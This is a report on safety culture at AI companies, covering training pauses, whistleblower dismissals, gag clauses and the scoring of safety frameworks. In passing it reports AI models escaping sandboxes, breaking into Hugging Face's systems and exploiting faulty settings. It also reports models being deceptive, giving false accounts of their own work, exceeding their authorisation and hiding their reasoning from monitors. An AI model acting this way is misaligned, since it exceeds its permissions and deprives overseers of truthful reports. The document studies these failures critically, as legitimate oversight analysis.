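A review should also lead to changes. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, and it added tests for it, including a misconfigured security puzzle with no permitted solution. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when employees tried out a model built for long tasks, it failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and turned those failures into tests. Such tests stop a company from forgetting a failure, but they do little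 to reveal one that nobody has seen yet.

Software can fill much of a near-miss log without engineers having to report their own mistakes. While its security tests were on hold, Anthropic searched records of recent internal tests for escapes and faulty settings. It found no case of a model breaking out in tests run inside its sandbox tools, but it did find various faulty settings that models had made use of. None of these had led to a break-in elsewhere, so a company that recorded only harmful incidents would have missed these near misses.

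People still have to judge what the software flags. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. A near-miss log should therefore include dismissed warnings and why each was dismissed, and a second reviewer should recheck a sample of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also monitored some activities more closely than others, and both then had serious incidents during evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated on employees' use of its models and on its largest training runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had good coverage of its internal agents but mostly reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the fact.

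### Rehearsals and assigned dissent

Having a model try to escape its sandbox can both test the sandbox and rehearse an emergency. Anthropic asks outside testers to have a model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before an evaluation, then try to escape, and stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. In September 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then fixed the flaws.

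That is direct evidence that rehearsals uncover technical weaknesses. Rehearsals reveal less about whether people will act on a warning. A company could test this by sending a realistic false alert to the night shift and timing how long staff take to stop the run.

A *pre-mortem* may work better than an appointed devil's advocate. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, recommend that before a release, staff imagine it has ended in disaster and write down the decisions that led there. Because everyone has to do this, someone with a real doubt isn't alone in raising problems. The paper also recommends that managers answer safety objections in writing and that staff have a way to raise objections with someone who isn't under pressure to ship the product.

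The sources report no trial of either practice at an AI company. Written replies seem especially promising because they take little effort and leave a record. A rule requiring them would have put the engineers' objection to the Challenger launch in front of the officials who gave final approval.

### Who safety staff answer to

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded what they could measure, which put ethical work at a disadvantage, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Raising a problem became a personal risk. Conditions may have changed since then, but the study shows how a company can hire people to find problems and then give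 them little influence over what happens next.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting towards failure as NASA did before the Challenger disaster, as the operators of Three Mile Island did, and as Boeing did before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. They describe four shared conditions: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. At Boeing, employees acting on behalf of the FAA did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. AI developers similarly write, run and enforce many of their own safety tests.

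The evidence for the older accidents is extensive, but for AI, Barkett and colleagues have mainly public facts, such as researchers who resigned and said their companies put products before safety, and OpenAI's account of its agents' escape. Their claim that these facts belong to the same slow drift is an analogy. They concede that "consistency is not proof" and that AI researchers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing was. All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so the comparison can't show how many organisations faced similar pressures and avoided one.

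One proposed way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting is to list every change to its safety policies and compare the dates with other events. A company that is learning would be expected to change its rules when it discovers something about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen them when a rival gets ahead.

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship it. OpenAI's formal arrangements do not go that far. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee's first members in 2024 included the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. OpenAI later made the committee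 independent and gave it authority to delay launches, Peters reported for The Verge.

### Stopping work at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its AI work several times in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

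The company's own tests gave it a second reason to slow down. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was following a rule it had already published, and it acted before it was sure the model had reached that level.

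OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating but concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence came from a test that gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving it. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result would be good enough.

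The company also introduced a rule for smaller emergencies. If its monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The people who want to continue must therefore show that the warning is wrong, unlike on the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers had to show that flying was dangerous. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company has not shown how often staff follow the rule when a deadline is close.

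In September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". We cannot tell from Jain's public role whether the head of safety could have blocked the release if other executives had wanted it.

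### Anthropic's partial pause

On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. It had also suspended outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Anthropic told Axios that it used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

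The two statements are compatible because Anthropic stopped some environments, not all work on a model. But it gave no exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the pause was already under way on 14 August. Most of the training had restarted by the end of the month, while some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic had also halted work before those incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were building them faster than they could check them. The company flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, and reinstated those environments only after fixing them.

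### A working culture or a response to pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote that "we" had paused training, without saying who gave the order or whether anyone had opposed it. Both also had reasons other than safety to pause, since they were preparing to sell shares to the public and more publicity about rogue agents could have hurt them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused.

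Anthropic's stops in February and April are the better evidence of a working culture, because staff responded to problems that the public did not know about and accepted a delay. But Anthropic described the stops only on 31 August, when it had an interest in showing that it had been careful, and outsiders can't know how often someone proposed a stop and lost the argument. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was costly and rested on internal tests that it could have kept quiet about. However, OpenAI was already under intense criticism for its agents' behaviour, so this decision alone can't show whether it has a working culture.

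A record of every request to stop work would be more informative. It would include who asked, who decided, how long the work stopped and whether the concern proved justified. Some concerns should turn out to be unfounded. If none did, staff would probably be waiting until they were certain before speaking up. The record should also show what happened to people who raised false alarms, and how often executives overruled a request to stop.

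A pause made under outside pressure still has some value, and nuclear utilities needed that pressure too. The better test is whether AI companies continue to pause work after journalists lose interest. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a dangerous product.

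Restarting training deserves the same attention as stopping it. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

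## Can employees of AI companies raise safety concerns without being punished?

If a manager gives a safety problem low priority, outsiders may never hear of it unless an employee takes it further. The engineer in the invented near miss could call an internal hotline, write to the board, report to a regulator or talk to a journalist. Each option bypasses someone with a reason to ignore her, but each also has drawbacks.

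### Where a worried employee can go

An employee with a safety concern risks least by telling her manager, who may be able to fix the problem that afternoon. This is little use if the manager caused the problem or has a release date to protect. Many people still raise concerns internally first. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's figure that three-quarters of the people it paid for reporting financial misconduct had first told their employer. The figure covers only people who later went to the regulator, so it doesn't measure how often an internal complaint works.

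An employee who reports a concern through a hotline may be able to stay anonymous, though in a small team the details can identify her. The people who answer the hotline may not understand the technical problem. Directors can overrule executives, but they depend on those executives for most of their information and may pass the complaint straight back to them. A regulator can demand documents, but usually only where a law applies, and much of what worries AI staff is legal. Whether the law protects the employee depends on what she reports and to whom.

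Going to the press can put pressure on a company faster than any other route, but it is also the riskiest. An employee who does so may break a confidentiality agreement, lose her job and face a lawsuit. A leak can also bring suspicion on uninvolved colleagues. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a critical book about the company, and its parent, Meta, obtained an order that stops her from disparaging it. A British member of parliament said that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for every breach, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily.

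### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company, and warned that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future. The agreements became public in May, and OpenAI dropped the clause. In July, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

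In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat reprinted it in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

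Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. Readers couldn't tell whether the signatories had few details to give or couldn't share them because of the confidentiality agreements they were protesting.

OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers that spring over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time there. It was unclear what the company thought they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI really fired him for raising security concerns with the board. That is his own account, but it circulated widely and could discourage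 other OpenAI employees from taking concerns to the board.

### Which companies publish their whistleblowing policies?

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. It examined Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. All six said they had a policy, but only OpenAI had published its policy, after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI's tracker still showed the same result in June 2026.

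If a company publishes its policy on raising concerns, employees can check whom it protects, which concerns it covers and who will investigate before they speak up. Pilots get the same advantage from the FAA's published conditions. Even looking up an internal policy may feel risky to an employee. One insider told AIWI that it was uncomfortable to ask about the procedures, and a former insider said that managers automatically heard about anyone who took the training on them. Publication would also let lawyers and rival companies' staff point out gaps in the policy. AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, and it is hard to think of a good reason to withhold them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives publishing the policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

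A good policy can still fail in practice, so AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of people who left after making a report. None of the six companies does. The share who left would probably be the most useful figure to a worried employee, though a company with only a handful of reports would have to combine several years to avoid identifying anyone. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which slightly more than half published some statistics of this kind.

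Companies may fear that a high number of reports would look bad. AIWI also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms, which found that firms with more reports had fewer government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The study can't show that the reports prevented the fines or lawsuits, because a well-run firm may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. But it fits Edmondson's explanation of the error counts in hospitals.

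### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times.

Much of the dispute concerns a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. People can read this text for signs that a model is planning to misbehave. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with co-authors from several leading developers, arguing that companies should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, prepared a draft urging companies not to adopt them. Balesni wrote a similar proposal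 inside OpenAI and says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had let METR investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack, a workplace messaging system, and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

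On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff questioned several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later the company called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

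Neither side disputes that outline, but they disagree about what, if anything, the researchers did wrong. The table draws on that account and on KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | They never shared it with anyone outside | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
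| Talking to outsiders | It was part of their work | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove her old access, opened a message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |
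| Explanation | The company gave them nothing in writing | It generally keeps employment matters private |

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October, urging the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its researchers keep talking to independent ones. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they wrote that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

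### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. Its explanations are also hard to reconcile. Wang says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but a spokeswoman later said the access was not the problem. The problem may have been what she did with the email, though Wang says she showed its contents to nobody and OpenAI has not publicly alleged otherwise.

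The researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said he believed he was fired for his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. The timing fits his explanation and a leak investigation equally well. OpenAI also appears to have tolerated a lot of criticism from the researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, who largely sides with them, quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had announced, as an OpenAI employee, that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone.

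Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI may no longer be able to prove it if they contained secrets, and the researchers can't use them to clear their names if they contained nothing improper.

The researchers may also have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may have punished them more harshly because they were troublesome. One could find out by comparing them with colleagues who did the same things, for example by checking whether others used Signal with outside researchers and still work at OpenAI. Johnston's test is similar. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the researchers' claim that they acted within "the working norms of the time". If most people in Korbak's job would have messaged Greenblatt on Signal, dismissing Korbak for doing so taught staff only that the norm had changed. OpenAI has a stronger case if they would have kept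 to Slack.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two fellow campaigners for whistleblowers write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it never promised to let any employee share anything by any means. But a company that dismisses someone it appointed to talk to an evaluator should be able to show that person the rule they broke.

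OpenAI's appeal to privacy deserves some sympathy, since publishing accusations against former employees could be unfair and lead to lawsuits. But privacy doesn't require the company to keep the reasons from the employees themselves. OpenAI could also show the evidence in confidence to an outside lawyer whom both sides accept, and publish only the lawyer's conclusion. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). An independent review would answer their request better than another assurance from the company.

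Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. How widespread this fear is remains unknown, because the three dismissed researchers are the main public source for the claim and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it on the record. Whoever is right about the dismissals, they can have this effect because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they aren't doing the same thing.

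### A lifetime ban on criticism at Google DeepMind

Three weeks after the OpenAI dismissals, a similar dispute began in London over what Google DeepMind's staff could say after leaving. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned over military work, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing, and that he had raised this formally in September without result. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* gives these dates.

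Current staff then looked at their own contracts. The Washington Post reviewed the wording and interviewed two employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared action by the company. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relays the Post's report that dozens of colleagues discussed the clause on an internal platform, and that some posted a "1984" emoji. On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and that contracts for new employees no longer forbade criticism after they left.

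Existing contracts still contain the clause. British law overrides it where it would prevent a protected disclosure, so one employee suspected that its purpose was to intimidate people. Google may instead have kept standard wording that nobody had reconsidered. In either case, an engineer deciding whether to speak to a journalist has to weigh a signed contract against an executive's message to staff, which a later executive could reverse. If Google doesn't intend to enforce the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it from every contract.

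The clause did not stop Liguori or Kirsch from speaking, but both had already resigned and were prepared to take the risk. We don't know whether it has suppressed any warning about a dangerous model, because they objected mostly to military work and the people such a clause silences are hard to count.

### Why people say nothing

Fear of dismissal is only part of why employees don't raise concerns. Insiders who spoke to AIWI often did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". For example, a manager can leave someone out of meetings or give an interesting project to somebody else, which is hard to address with a policy against retaliation. AIWI campaigns on behalf of whistleblowers, so the people who agree to talk to it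 may be more distrustful than their colleagues.

Research on the wider software industry also points to a lack of power. For *It's about Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved, because their own positions were insecure or their employers had incentives not to resolve them. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need collective power to act on ethical problems, as well as help noticing them.

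AI staff have begun to raise concerns together. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Wang, who was one of them, roughly guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of the staff at frontier developers. A company can hardly fire that many people, so signing is safer than complaining alone. But a letter that a thousand people can sign has to be general, so employees can't use it to report a specific problem such as a failed test.

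Other staff have gone to the press anonymously. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that people at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the sources said that some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or made up explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had sometimes been unable to control them. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that they thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

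OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders wanted training to stop, while others believed the problems could be fixed.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and they are unlikely to have all invented the same worry. But they are a small, self-selected part of two large workforces, so the report can't show how common the worry is. Outsiders also can't check anonymous claims about models that only insiders have used. The sources presumably stayed anonymous to protect their jobs, but this made their warning much less useful to a regulator or evaluator who wanted to ask follow-up questions.

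### Rules for talking to outsiders

An approved outsider, such as an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, could ask that second question without the employee going to the press. But employees need to know what they may say. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The company needs such rules too, because an employee free to talk to any friend at a safety non-profit could pass on secrets worth billions, even by accident.

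Anthropic partly addressed this question in October 2026, when it announced that METR's staff would get access to its systems much like an employee's. It told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as the architectures of its models. The company therefore has to list its secrets in advance, and employees can share everything else with METR. This is much safer for a nervous engineer than having to get permission for each conversation.

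A fuller set of rules could borrow from the aviation scheme. The company would name the approved people, since researchers move between organisations, as Greenblatt did when METR later hired him. It would provide one recorded messaging channel, so that an honest employee could prove what she had said. Someone would answer questions about borderline cases in writing within a day. An employee who disclosed something by mistake and reported it within ten days would keep her job, unless she had done it repeatedly. The rules would not protect anyone who sold secrets or sent them to a competitor, just as the aviation scheme does not protect pilots who commit crimes.

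Employees are unlikely to use a recorded channel to complain about managers who can read it. They would need a second channel for those complaints, perhaps to an outside lawyer who can take the matter to the board or a regulator without naming the employee. The company could ban disappearing messages on the recorded channel and still allow them on the second.

Rules like these would settle most cases, but they would have been hard to apply to the warning that Balesni and Korbak wanted to give. It concerned architectures, which Anthropic's staff may not discuss with METR. An employee can sometimes describe the hazard without the design, for example by saying that the next model will write down far less of its reasoning, without saying how. Balesni says he did something like this when he removed the secrets from his proposal. But even the fact that such a model works might be valuable to a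 competitor. If a company forbids its staff to mention a design to outsiders, some outsider still needs a way to find out whether the design makes the model harder to control.

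## Do AI companies' published safety rules let outsiders hold them to account?

Outsiders who can't question a company's staff have to rely on what the company publishes. For frontier developers, these are mainly the safety framework and the system cards, which a reader can check against each other. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. When it releases its next model, a reader can look up the test results and safeguards in the system card and ask whether the company kept its promise.

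System cards grew out of two academic proposals. Timnit Gebru and colleagues wanted every dataset to come with a datasheet on where the data came from and how it was collected. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues wanted every model to come with a model card, a short report on its intended uses and how well it performs. Safety frameworks are newer. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

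Outsiders can't check a company's safety framework against its model card if either document is missing or the company changes it at a convenient moment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in hacking tests. The company left those thresholds out of the final version in August.

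### How much companies disclose

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a score for how much companies disclose about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check for 100 items, from the sources of the training data to the results of risk tests, and award a point for each item a company adequately discloses. They wanted to track whether developers were becoming more or less open.

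| Edition | Average score | Companies | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 41 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers searched for the other six |

These averages are a poor guide to the trend. In 2024 companies could earn points by putting unpublished information in their reports, and on average they did so for 16.6 items. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rewrote the list of items, made several of them harder to satisfy and added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency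 Index*, 2025).

Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon this emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.

IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies scored much higher than those that sell to consumers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

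The index also measures little about safety in particular, because a company gets as many points for disclosing its water use as for disclosing its risk tests. But one finding bears directly on safety claims. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its models. The same kind of overlap inflated the students' score in the invented X-ray exercise.

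### What companies promise

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies commit to in the twelve frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, if the company did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, and wording such as "we may" earned less than "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

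Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. Low scores were likely because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and the field is young. But a company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could promise far more than they do just by making commitments that others in the industry have already made.

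Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture. Nvidia did best, with 75 per cent, for promising to make attention to risk part of its engineers' daily work, interview teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Frameworks varied more on whether staff can speak up. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90 per cent, partly for letting staff report breaches anonymously. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped G42 write its framework. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

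These scores do not show that Nvidia's engineers notice more hazards than OpenAI's. They show that Nvidia wrote more about noticing them.

### Does this reward good writing?

A company could raise its score on either scale by improving how it writes its documents, without changing its safety tests. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend considerably on the effort companies put into reporting. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 per cent to 20, because Meta made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Scoring documents may therefore encourage *symbolic compliance*, in which a company carries out a safety procedure for show, with no effect on what it builds or releases. It may also underrate a company that takes great care but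 writes little about it.

People can't check whether a company has kept a promise unless they can tell what it means. If a company promises to test its models every six months, a journalist can ask for the date of the last test, but nobody can catch the company missing a test if it only promised to test "regularly". OpenAI's published rule on "Critical" hacking ability was clear enough for outsiders to know that the company was supposed to slow down over Astra. They couldn't have told whether OpenAI was keeping its word if it had promised only to "consider appropriate measures".

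This is a reason to score documents as a first step. Somebody still has to compare a company's promises with what it does, which may require inside access. The promises also have to last long enough for anyone to check them. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100 per cent and the South Korean company Naver 90 per cent for specifying when they would retest their models. Anthropic's triggers for retesting included a fourfold increase in effective computing power, and Naver's included a sixfold increase in performance. By July 2026 both companies had dropped those triggers.

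### Counting silent changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much a reader could learn about such changes from a company's own account of its revision. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve frameworks and the changelogs and announcements that companies published with them.

Zhu defines a *commitment* as any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether it writes "must", "will" or only "may". "We test models before release" counts as a firm commitment, because companies' policies use the present tense for standing practices. For each of twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu checked whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment in the older version, or moved it to another document, and looked for new commitments in the newer version. A change is *material* if it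 alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result.

Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's account would learn about each material change. It is *announced* if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without making the direction or substance clear. Otherwise it is *silent*. This gives two rates:

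- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose the company in the invented near miss revises its framework and explains the revision in a blog post. It makes ten material changes.

| Change | Direction | What the company writes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for escapes happen "regularly", not "every month" | Weaker | "We updated our testing schedule" | Partial |
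| An outside evaluator "may", not "will", check the tests | Weaker | Nothing | Silent |
| The promise to publish near misses disappears | Removed | Nothing | Silent |
| An escape no longer triggers a pause in training | Weaker | "We will no longer pause automatically" | Announced |
| The alarm threshold is "many runs", not "1 run in 100" | Weaker | "We refined our alarm threshold" | Partial |
| A separate team no longer has to read the logs | Weaker | Nothing | Silent |
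| The board gets results within 7 days, not 30 | Stronger | "The board will see results sooner" | Announced |
| Tests cover all agents, not just those that write code | Stronger | "We revised which agents we test" | Partial |
| Staff get an anonymous hotline | New | "We are opening a hotline" | Announced |
| The company will publish a yearly safety report | New | "We will report every year" | Announced |

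Of the ten changes, three are silent and three are partially announced. The rate of silent change is 60 per cent on the strict reading, which counts partially announced changes as silent, and 30 per cent on the lenient reading, which doesn't. Six of the eight changes to existing commitments weaken or remove one. On the strict reading, five of those six are silent, compared with one of the two that strengthen a commitment.

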